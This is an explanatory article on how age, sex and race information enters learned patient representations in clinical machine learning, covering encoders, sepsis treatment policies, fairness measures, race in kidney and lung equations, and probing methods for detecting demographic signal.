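# Demographic information in learned patient representations: how it affects clinical decisions and how it is measured

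## What is a learned patient representation, and how do demographics enter it?

A learned patient representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers into which a trained model, called the encoder, compresses a patient's data for other models to use. A small model that makes one prediction from the list is called a head. Researchers compress hospital records because they have a very large number of columns, many of them empty. In *Fair Patient Model*, Sivarajkumar, Huang and Wang (2023) still had 16,965 columns per patient after cleaning one intensive-care database, and their encoder reduced these to 500 numbers.

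One encoder can serve many heads, and the people who build the heads often cannot change it. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* describes a chest X-ray encoder that outside developers reach only through a programming interface. They send an image and receive a list of numbers, but cannot access the encoder's weights. Every head therefore starts from the information the encoder has put into that list, which usually includes the patient's age, sex and race as well as the illness.

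### From a patient's record to a recommendation

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman is in intensive care with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Her monitors and blood tests produce repeated measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure, lactate and creatinine. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, used 33 such measurements from septic patients. They carried the last value forward for a limited time to fill gaps, used values from similar patients for the rest, and put every measurement on a common scale. At each step in the record, their simplest recurrent encoder combines the 33 values and the treatment with its own output from the previous step to produce an updated list of numbers. They tried lists of 4 to 256 numbers, and accuracy stopped improving beyond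 about 64.

Notes and images need their own preparation. Sivarajkumar and colleagues used a topic model to describe each patient's clinical notes as weights on 100 groups of related words, then joined those weights to the rest of the record. X-rays usually get a separate encoder. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used several, including RAD-DINO, a radiology model that turns each image into 768 numbers. In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026), an additional small network maps the X-ray numbers into the same space as the health-record numbers before the model combines the two. Suppose a combined encoder like this represents the woman as a single vector, z, of 64 numbers. None of these numbers has to correspond to anything a doctor would name.

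Two heads now use z. The first predicts death. In its simplest form it holds 64 weights, w, and a constant, b, and computes the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where w·z is the sum of each number in z times its weight. Sivarajkumar and colleagues trained classifiers on their 500-number vectors to predict death within 30, 60 and 90 days and within a year.

The second head recommends a dose. Killian and colleagues divided doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, into five levels each, giving 25 combinations. For a given z, the head estimates how well the patient would eventually do after each combination and picks the best, excluding combinations with too little support in the records of similar patients. The resulting rule for choosing doses based on a patient's state is called a treatment policy. Learning a policy from records of past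 care, without trying new treatments on patients, is called offline reinforcement learning.

### Training an encoder

Training sets the encoder's weights through a task whose answers are already in the data, such as reconstructing the input. In the denoising autoencoder that Sivarajkumar and colleagues used as their baseline, a random mask m sets some entries of the input x to zero, which gives x̃ = x ⊙ m. The encoder computes h = f(x̃W + b), and a second network, the decoder, computes x′ = g(hW′ + b′), where W, W′, b and b′ are adjustable weights and f and g are fixed functions. Training adjusts the weights until x′ is close to the original x, including the masked entries. After training, h serves as the representation.

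Killian and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the next observation. Its encoder ψ turns the history H of measurements and treatments up to time t into a state, S = ψ(H). A decoder φ then predicts the next set of measurements from the state and the treatment A that the patient received, φ(S, A). The training error is the mean squared difference between this prediction and what the monitors and laboratory recorded next.

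Image encoders can also learn by matching images to reports. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained some encoders this way in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, using batches of 256 X-rays and their radiology reports. One encoder turns each X-ray into a vector, and another does the same for each report. Training moves each X-ray's vector closer to its own report's vector and away from those of the other 255 reports in the batch. The team trained other encoders to predict disease labels or to recognise two altered copies of one X-ray as the same image.

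None of these tasks has the patient's sex or race as its target, but all of them favour keeping any information that lowers the error. Haemoglobin runs lower in women than in men, so an encoder that represents sex can predict a masked haemoglobin value a little better. Matching to reports rewards demographic information more directly, because reports often state the patient's age or sex. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), for example, prints a sample report whose patient history describes a 61-year-old man.

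### Explicit inputs and indirect signals

Demographics enter a representation explicitly when researchers supply them as inputs. In one arm of their sepsis experiment, Killian and colleagues added five variables that they call demographic: age, gender, weight, whether the patient was on a ventilator, and whether this was a readmission. Race was not among them, which limits what the experiment can show about it. Sivarajkumar and colleagues used demographic as well as clinical fields from their database.

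Demographic information can also enter a representation indirectly, through other data that correlate with the attribute. An X-ray encoder like RAD-DINO receives only pixels, yet Askari and Golnari could separate women from men almost perfectly using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a fixed representation. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a linear classifier on another frozen encoder predicted sex, age and race from chest X-rays better than board-certified radiologists did. Visual inspection of the embeddings can miss this information. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found no clear grouping by demographic attribute in two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, although the embeddings did encode the attributes.

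Deleting the age, sex and race columns from the input removes only the explicit demographic information. The record of the woman with sepsis would still contain her haemoglobin, notes and X-ray, which can reveal demographics indirectly.

### What recorded race, sex and age stand for

The demographic label the probe predicts comes from an administrative record and may be wrong. In *The Sociodemographic Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Franklin, Stephens and colleagues (2024) list typing mistakes, inconsistent coding and missing entries among the errors in health records, and note that some patients seek care using another person's documents.

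They also advise treating race as a social construct rather than a genetic one. Recorded race is at best a loose guide to ancestry, and it is associated with differences in income, insurance and past care. At the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC data, a patient's recorded race can differ between admissions, so research teams use the most frequent entry. Researchers also choose different categories. Lotfinia and colleagues compared White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino patients, while Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, sorted patients from the same hospital into White, Black, Asian and Other. In the self-reported race labels that Askari and Golnari used for the Stanford data, Hispanic patients are spread across the race groups.

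Sex appears as male or female. Killian and colleagues call the variable gender and Kim and colleagues call it biological sex, though both took it from the same hospital's records. It is impossible to tell from such a field whether an entry reflects the patient's anatomy, the patient's identity or a clerk's assumption.

Of the demographic attributes, age is the closest to a plain measurement. It also carries clinical information, since enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs become more common with age and are visible on X-rays. But MIMIC-IV records everyone over 89 as 91 to protect privacy, and most studies group ages into a few wide bands.

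### The MIMIC and CheXpert datasets

Most of the research uses data from two American hospitals. MIMIC comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 40,000 patients from 2001 to 2012 and is the source for the sepsis work and the 500-number vectors above. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) extends the collection to 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, of whom 65,366 had at least one intensive-care stay. The tables hold laboratory results, drugs, diagnoses, charted vital signs and dates of death up to a year after discharge.

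*MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) is a companion to MIMIC-IV that contains 377,110 chest X-ray images with written reports. It includes patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, along with all their other chest X-rays from those years. A shared patient number links the two datasets, so researchers can match an X-ray to the same person's diagnoses and recorded race. These patients are sicker than those an outpatient clinic would see.

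*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital from 2002 to 2017. A rule-based program searched the radiologists' reports and marked 14 observations, such as pneumonia or "No Finding", as positive, negative or uncertain for each study. CheXpert Plus later added the reports and eight patient fields, including age, sex, race, ethnicity and insurance.

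The labels record what a report mentions, so they may not match what the image shows. Chambon and colleagues checked the original labelling program with the F1 score, which combines missed and false labels and equals 1 when there are neither. The program scored 0.92 against radiologists who read the reports but only 0.35 against radiologists who looked at the images. If reports are less complete for one group of patients, a model's measured error for that group will be inaccurate.

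*Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025) describes MIMIC-CXR and the NIH's ChestX-ray14 as the most widely used X-ray collections. But ChestX-ray14 has no race labels, and of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues assembled, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had them. Research on race and X-ray models therefore relies largely on data from Boston and Stanford.

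### Measures of performance and fairness

Suppose that a head scores 1,000 patients for pneumonia, of whom 100 have it. The counts are invented.

| Score | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 60 | 90 |
| Middle (0.3 to 0.7) | 30 | 270 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 10 | 540 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

A hospital must choose a threshold to act on the scores. At a threshold of 0.7, the model flags 60 of the 100 patients with pneumonia, so its sensitivity is 60%. It also flags 90 of the 900 without pneumonia, a false positive rate of 10%. The underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom the model classifies as healthy, is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 40%.

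AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for the table is 0.825, counting a pair of patients in the same band as one half.

A subgroup gap is the difference in any of these measures between patient groups, and its size depends on the measure. Suppose a second group has the same mix of patients, but the model gives all of them slightly higher scores. The AUROC stays the same because the order within the group hasn't changed, but more patients cross the 0.7 threshold, so sensitivity and the false positive rate both rise.

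Fairness criteria state which quantities should match across groups:

- Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of patients in every group.
- Equalized odds holds when sensitivity and the false positive rate are each the same in every group.
- Calibration by group holds when, among patients with a predicted risk of, say, 20%, about 20% have the outcome in every group.

### Encoding, dependence and subgroup gaps

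Researchers ask whether a probe can read a demographic attribute from the representation (encoding), whether a head's predictions get worse when the attribute's signal is removed (dependence), and whether some patient groups get worse results than others (subgroup gaps). Many proposals for fairer models assume that each leads to the next. For example, they assume that if the encoder picks up race, the head will use it and one group will get worse results. But the head may not use race even when the encoder picks it up, and using race may not give any group worse results.

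A patient's vector can encode sex without sex affecting a prediction made from it. Suppose that being female shifts the vector from z to z + v. A probe can detect the shift. The score from a linear head that predicts death changes by w·v, where w is the head's weights, so if w·v is zero, the score does not change. Kim and colleagues found something close to this in MIMIC-CXR. Probes predicted sex from X-ray embeddings with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing the linear signal for sex lowered the accuracy of disease prediction by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing its signal lowered accuracy by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes they tested. Their method removes only what a linear model can use, so a more complex head might still use sex.

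A head's dependence on demographic information can also occur without a performance gap between groups, and vice versa. A head may use age because age predicts disease, yet be equally accurate for young and old patients. A head that doesn't use group membership may still make worse predictions for a group with poorer images, less reliable labels or a different mix of illnesses. Kim and colleagues measured an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between the best- and worst-served race groups, while removing the race signal changed accuracy by 0.0015 and barely changed the gap. Part of that 0.069 is probably noise from the smaller groups, since the average AUROC for each group lay between 0.752 and 0.767.

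In other cases, removing demographic information from a representation does reduce the gap between groups. When Askari and Golnari erased the linear signal for age, sex and race from one encoder's CheXpert embeddings, the gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054.

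## Does adding demographic variables improve performance?

Adding demographic variables can improve a clinical model's average accuracy, but the gain is often small, and predictions may get worse for some groups of patients. In an early test with learned patient representations, Killian and colleagues (2020) added age, gender and three other variables to several encoders, then learned sepsis treatment policies from the resulting representations.

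### The 2020 sepsis experiment

The data came from 19,418 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, just over 9% of whom died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. Each record ran from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps. The encoder learned by predicting the 33 measurements at the next step.

In some versions the encoder also received age, gender, weight, ventilator use and readmission, which Killian and colleagues called "demographic context". Race was not included. They wanted the main inputs to be continuous measurements that change over time, so they took out everything binary or categorical, including ventilator use, even though it is a treatment. Several of the 33 measurements concern oxygen, and knowing whether a patient is on a ventilator should help to predict them, so some of the benefit credited to demographics may come from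 ventilator use. They did not test the five variables separately.

The seven encoder designs differ in how they use the patient's history. The table gives the lowest error each design reached and whether its best versions included the five extra variables.

| Encoder | Use of the patient's history | Lowest error | Extra variables in the lowest-error version? | Extra variables behind the best policy? |
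|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | One time step only | 0.480 | Yes | Yes |
| Basic recurrent network (RNN) | Updates a running summary at each step | 0.466 | Yes | Yes |
| Approximate information state | As the RNN, but the decoder also receives the current treatment | 0.468 | Yes | Yes |
| Decoupled dynamics module | Recurrent, with extra training to infer which treatment the patient received | 0.465 | Yes | Yes |
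| Deep signature transform | Computes summary statistics of the whole sequence | 0.586 | No | Yes |
| ODE-RNN | Recurrent, with a learned differential equation between steps | 0.470 | Yes | No |
| Neural CDE | Follows a smooth curve fitted through the measurements | 0.489 | Yes | Yes |

The measurements share a common scale, on which always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. Six of the seven designs had their lowest error with demographic inputs, but the size of the gain is unclear because the published summary lists only the best version of each design. Killian and colleagues say in their discussion that demographic inputs gave the best policy for every design, but the ODE-RNN is an exception in their results.

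Lower prediction error did not reliably lead to a better policy. The neural CDE had the second-highest error of the seven models but by far the best policy. The decoupled dynamics module had the lowest error, yet its policy did worse than the plain autoencoder's. So the fact that demographic inputs improved prediction of the next measurements is weak evidence that they improve treatment.

### Severity scores that already contain age

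The same experiment tested whether representations track three scores that hospitals use to grade how ill a patient is: SOFA, SAPS II and OASIS. Left alone, they did not. The average correlation between the representations and each score was within 0.01 of zero. Killian and colleagues then rewarded correlation during training by minimising

prediction error − λρ,

where ρ is the correlation with the scores and λ sets how much it counts. Correlations rose to between 0.31 and 0.66. Adding the five variables raised them further for SAPS II (by 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the encoder) and for OASIS (by 0.04 to 0.06), but made no consistent difference for SOFA.

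Killian and colleagues took this as a sign that severity scores are strongly entangled with demographics. Much of the pattern comes from how the scores are calculated. SAPS II and OASIS include points for age, and OASIS also includes points for mechanical ventilation. SOFA grades six organ systems and doesn't include age. An encoder that receives age can reproduce the age part of a score directly, so the higher correlation doesn't show that older patients' organs were in worse condition. Tracking the scores slightly worsened predictions of the next measurements and didn't improve the policies.

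### How the policies were learned

Killian and colleagues learned their policies with discretized batch-constrained Q-learning. For each state S and treatment A, the method estimates a value Q(S, A), which is the outcome to expect if the patient gets A now and the policy chooses every treatment after that. It works through consecutive steps in the records and moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(S′, A′),

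where r is the reward at that step, S′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the possible next treatments A′.

Taking a maximum is risky when the records are fixed. If hardly anyone in state S′ received a dose, its estimated value is unreliable, and taking the maximum tends to select overestimates. Batch-constrained Q-learning therefore excludes rare treatments. It estimates how often clinicians choose each treatment in a given state, and keeps only those that are at least a fraction τ as common as the most common one. Killian and colleagues set τ to 0.3, so if clinicians gave the most common combination to 40% of similar patients, the policy can't recommend any combination they gave to fewer than 12%.

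### What past records can show about a new policy

No patient received treatment from these policies. Killian and colleagues instead estimated how well each policy would have done with weighted importance sampling, which reweights past patients according to how closely their care matched the policy. The estimate is

V = Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ,

where Rₙ is the outcome of patient n and wₙ is that patient's weight. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) gives the weight as a product over all the patient's time steps,

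wₙ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment that the patient actually received, and π_b is the clinicians' probability of choosing it.

In an example with two patients, one survived (R = 1) and the other died (R = 0). If the policy was twice as likely as the clinicians to choose the survivor's treatment and half as likely to choose the other patient's, the weights are 2 and 0.5. The estimated survival rate is 2/2.5, or 80%, although half of the patients survived.

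The products become extreme over many time steps. Seventy-two hours of care in four-hour steps involve about 18 decisions, so a ratio of 2 at every step gives a weight of 262,144, and a ratio of one half gives its reciprocal. A policy that always picks one treatment is even harder to evaluate, because a single disagreement with the clinicians makes the weight zero. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses the common remedy of mixing a small share ε of the clinicians' behaviour into the policy. Each disagreement then multiplies the weight by ε, so if ε is 0.01, three disagreements shrink the weight by a factor of a million.

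The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how many patients effectively contribute to the estimate. It equals the number of patients when all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as one patient's weight dominates. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients for a policy recommending blood thinners and related drugs after a stroke. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports 1.0 out of 500 for both a learned sepsis policy and a policy that chose treatments at random.

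Killian and colleagues tested on about 2,900 patients. Their plots show how much the estimates varied over five training runs, but that variation could be small even if a few patients dominated the estimate in every run. They also picked each design's best policy by its score on the test patients, which tends to overstate how well that policy performs.

Confounding would remain a problem even with a large effective sample. If doctors give lower doses to very frail patients and the record doesn't mention frailty, low doses look harmful because those patients die more often, and a policy that recommends high doses gets a good score. Demographic inputs can reduce this problem if age partly reflects frailty, but they can also add to it if doctors treated some groups differently for reasons unrelated to their medical needs. The 2020 estimates suggest that demographic inputs deserve further testing,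 but they can't show that more patients would survive if models used them.

Adding sensitive attributes also raised the value of a policy for opioid counselling, so the sepsis result is not unique. But Killian and colleagues did not compare results for men and women or for younger and older patients. They left fairness to future work, along with whether demographic inputs bias the representation in ways that reduce performance.

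### Race in kidney and lung equations

Doctors have argued most about race, which the sepsis experiment left out. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their equations for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two other societies kept it in calculators for chest surgery and for fractures from osteoporosis. They argued that removing it would reduce accuracy too much and that the loss would be unfair to underserved patients.

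The kidney equation estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. More creatinine usually means weaker kidneys. The older equation raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, and *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces this to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle on average. The adjustment could affect who qualified for a transplant, because US patients can start to accrue waiting time once their estimated rate is 20 or lower. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get an adjusted estimate of 20.9 and couldn't start accruing time until the disease got worse.

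In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force, which in 2021 recommended an equation that estimates kidney function without using race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that the US transplant network then required race-free estimates from July 27, 2022.

The effect of omitting race on accuracy is still in dispute. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of another blood marker of kidney function, finds that the new equation without race slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in everyone else. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two major studies with conflicting results. One found that the new equation sorted patients into stages of kidney disease about as well as the old one, with a modest bias, while the other found larger bias and poorer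 accuracy. Both studies reported that cystatin C was promising because equations based on it are about equally accurate whatever the patient's race.

The effect of the change also depends on the population. In *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a study of 21,617 people in Amsterdam, the new equation modestly increased kidney disease diagnoses among people of African ancestry but barely changed who was diagnosed overall.

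Lung function shows that an equation without race can still contain an assumption about race. Doctors compare how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Black Americans have lower average readings than White Americans. If the expected value for Black patients is lower too, damage from polluted air or hazardous work can pass as normal. In 2022 the new reference equations replaced the separate expected values with a single one that averages across groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured where the new value falls between the old ones:

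φ = (new value − old value for Black patients) / (old value for White patients − old value for Black patients).

φ is the share of the gap that the equation treats as damage, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The estimate for Black adults is about 0.62, so the new equation behaves as if 62% of the gap comes from harmful exposures. That figure results from the way the equation averages the groups, not from a deliberate choice, and the true share could be higher or lower.

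An adjustment can also help a group in one decision and harm it in another. In 1978, US safety rules for cotton workers required a racial adjustment to lung tests so that employers wouldn't turn away healthy Black applicants. In a clinic, the same adjustment may delay diagnosis for Black patients.

An alternative to using race is to measure what it stands in for, as cystatin C may do for the kidney equation. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a general procedure for this. The procedure identifies individual characteristics that explain the differences between groups, builds equations from them without the demographic variable, and compares these with the adjusted equations on data from other populations. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* notes that American heart-risk guidance has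 also replaced race, and now uses kidney disease, severity of diabetes and social deprivation, while Singapore's guidance still uses ethnicity. The approach works only if the replacement variables have been measured equally well in every group.

### Correcting for unequal data quality

When the quality of the data differs between groups, a model may need race to weight its other inputs correctly. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years, partly from self-reported family history of the disease.

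Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know whether they had one, even though they developed the cancer slightly more often. Zink and colleagues infer that family history is recorded less reliably for Black participants. If so, a "no" from a Black participant is less reassuring than one from a White participant.

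The model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, and a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26. The model with race could give it a different weight for each group, and a reported family history multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants and by about 1.0 (1.80 × 0.56) for Black participants. Among participants who reported no family history, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants.

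Adding race barely changed AUROC, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. A uniform shift in a group's scores doesn't change its AUROC, so this gain must come from changes to the other weights, mainly the one on family history. Calibration improved more clearly. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race reduced both errors. Adding race also affected who might be screened, raising Black participants' share of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

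Factors other than poor recording, such as differences in income or access to care, could have produced this pattern. The result held when Zink and colleagues controlled for education, income and insurance, which makes those explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Groups whose predictions get worse

Adding a demographic variable can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate for one group. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes two conditions that a model should meet before it uses a group attribute. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would from a model without the attribute, and no group should be able to get more accurate predictions by reporting membership in a different group. Checking both conditions requires training only one additional model, without the attribute.

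Their invented example shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose a disease affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women in a sample, but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men. Without age and sex, the best model classifies everyone as healthy and makes 50 errors. A simple model with age and sex adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female. It makes the fewest errors by classifying everyone except the older men as ill. This reduces the errors to 24, but all of them are young women, whom the first model classified correctly. The second model has no term for being both young and female, so it can't represent their lower risk.

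Suriyakumar and colleagues tested six clinical datasets, using age and sex as the group attributes in five and age and HIV status in the sixth. Adding a separate term for each attribute to a logistic regression, the standard approach, lowered overall error on new patients in only one dataset. In four datasets, at least one group did significantly worse on one of the two conditions. More flexible models, including neural networks, also had failures, and no single way of including the attributes worked in every case.

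Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was neither Black nor White. The test set had only about 400 patients in six groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. They recommend using race in a clinical model only when there is evidence that it helps, but still collecting it to check the model's accuracy for each group.

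Zink and colleagues avoided one cause of such failures by letting the weight on family history differ by race. But a developer has to know which inputs need separate weights, and splitting the data more finely leaves fewer patients for estimating each one.

### Models trained on health records

Newer models that learn from whole patient records often take age and sex as inputs. Some leave out race, as does the model in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026). *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* (2025) proposes a pretrained model built mainly around age and gender to support predictions for many diseases.

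It is often hard to tell how much demographic inputs contribute to performance. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* compares CEHR-GPT, a record-based model, with simpler models on 26 types of cancer. All the models receive demographics along with diagnoses, drugs and procedures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of demographics.

In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) used a model to predict complications in cancer patients from age and 39 laboratory tests. When they blanked out one input at a time, age mattered most for predicting cardiovascular disease and death, though no single input changed AUROC by more than 0.046. This shows how much the finished model relied on age, but a model trained without age might recover some of the same information from the laboratory tests.

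Language models may apply associations from earlier training to demographic inputs. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) reports that demographics improved the models' overall predictions, but widened the imbalance between racial groups and between men and women in one of its two collections of patient notes. The study also tested the models on a patient's race, ethnicity or gender alone, and concluded that some of the gain may come from unstable group-level shortcuts.

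Adding race to a model can change its predictions for whole groups even when it adds almost nothing to accuracy. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, one with race and one without. Both started from the same weights and processed the data in the same order, and the team repeated the training 50 times to average out chance differences. AUROC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. But adding race raised the predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. In a version of the data with equal numbers from each group, shuffling the race labels removed nearly all the shift.

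The direction of the shift matches past admissions, as the hospital admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. Adding race to the cancer model also moved predictions towards each group's actual rate, which put more Black participants in the high-risk group. But cancer is a disease, while admission is a decision by hospital staff. If staff admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than their illness warranted, the model with race would repeat that pattern. If those patients were less ill in ways that the other inputs missed, the lower predictions would be correct. Admission records alone can't show which explanation is right.

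## How is encoded demographic information detected?

Researchers usually detect demographic information in a representation by training a probe to predict a demographic attribute from it. Training a probe takes little compute, but its score depends on which patients and which vector the researchers choose. A probe can also succeed simply because two groups have different diseases.

### A probe step by step

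Askari and Golnari probed three image encoders using 15,000 CheXpert patients. They first froze each encoder, so that the demographic labels couldn't change its weights, and ran every X-ray through it. The patients had 44,622 images in total, so they averaged the vectors from each patient's images into one.

The second step is to split the data by patient. If X-rays of the same woman appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can match her pacemaker to her recorded sex without learning anything that applies to other women. Askari and Golnari divided the patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

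The third step is to train the classifier. For an attribute with two recorded values, such as sex, a linear probe has the same formula as the head that predicts death, but its weights and constant are trained to predict the attribute instead.

Finally, researchers compute AUROC on the held-out patients. With more than two groups, they compute it for each group against all the others and take the average. For RAD-DINO, the radiology encoder, Askari and Golnari obtained 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age group and 0.78 for race. They obtained 0.89, 0.78 and 0.68 for BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on scientific images and their captions. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so its scores may be lower on X-rays from elsewhere.

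Some studies instead report accuracy, which needs to be compared with the accuracy of guessing. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict five categories of recorded race from a language model's internal vectors for hospital notes. They tested equal numbers of notes from each category, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The probe was right about 23% of the time using the vector for the last piece of text, and about 32% using the average over the whole text. The model and notes were the same in both cases, so a probe result applies to the vector tested, not to the model as a whole.

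Class predictions alone can't show that a representation has no information about gender, because a probe can put every patient in the same class even when its scores separate women from men. *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) reports that gender probes on four kinds of embedding put every test patient in the same class, and interprets this as near-chance information about gender. However, a probe that gives every woman a score of 0.45 for being female and every man 0.40 would also label everyone male at a threshold of 0.5, yet its AUROC would be 1.

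### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe succeeds if some weighted sum of the numbers in a representation separates the groups. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can also use other combinations, such as products. Suppose two of the numbers are always 1 or −1, with the same sign in women and opposite signs in men. If each number is equally often 1 and −1 in both sexes, no weighted sum of the two separates women from men, but their product is always 1 in women and −1 in men.

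The linear probe shows roughly what demographic information a linear head could use, while the nonlinear probe comes closer to showing what anyone with access to the vectors could recover.

Linear and MLP probes often perform similarly on unmodified embeddings. Probing RAD-DINO, Askari and Golnari obtained an AUROC for race of 0.802 with a linear probe and 0.804 with an MLP. For age, the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe (0.853 against 0.872), perhaps because it has more weights to learn from the same patients.

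Linear and MLP probes give different results once researchers remove the linear signal. When Askari and Golnari did this, the linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but the MLP's was still 0.994. Kim and colleagues found the same with a different removal method, after which an MLP still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Near-chance performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

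### Controls for a probe

**Random labels.** A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models. They gave each word a random label, trained the same probe on those labels, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

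Linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. Later work disputes what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the vectors came from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

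Memorising helps in the language tests because the same words recur in the test data. It can't help when no patient appears in both the training and test data, because the training data then contains no information about a new patient's random label. A probe trained on random labels should therefore score at chance, and a clearly higher score points to an error in the split. Shuffling the labels many times also shows how much scores vary by chance. In *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models*, a probe sorted 622 donors into four age classes using representations of their cells. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 32.2%, while 95% of the shuffled runs scored 26.4% or less.

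**An untrained encoder.** The same cell study gave its probe a simple 50-number summary of the raw gene data, and accuracy rose to 38.4%. The age signal was already in the raw data, and the trained encoder had not made it easier to find. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) ran a similar check on CheXpert in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, probing for race using four versions of one encoder. The table gives the AUROC for each group against the other two.

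| Training of the encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

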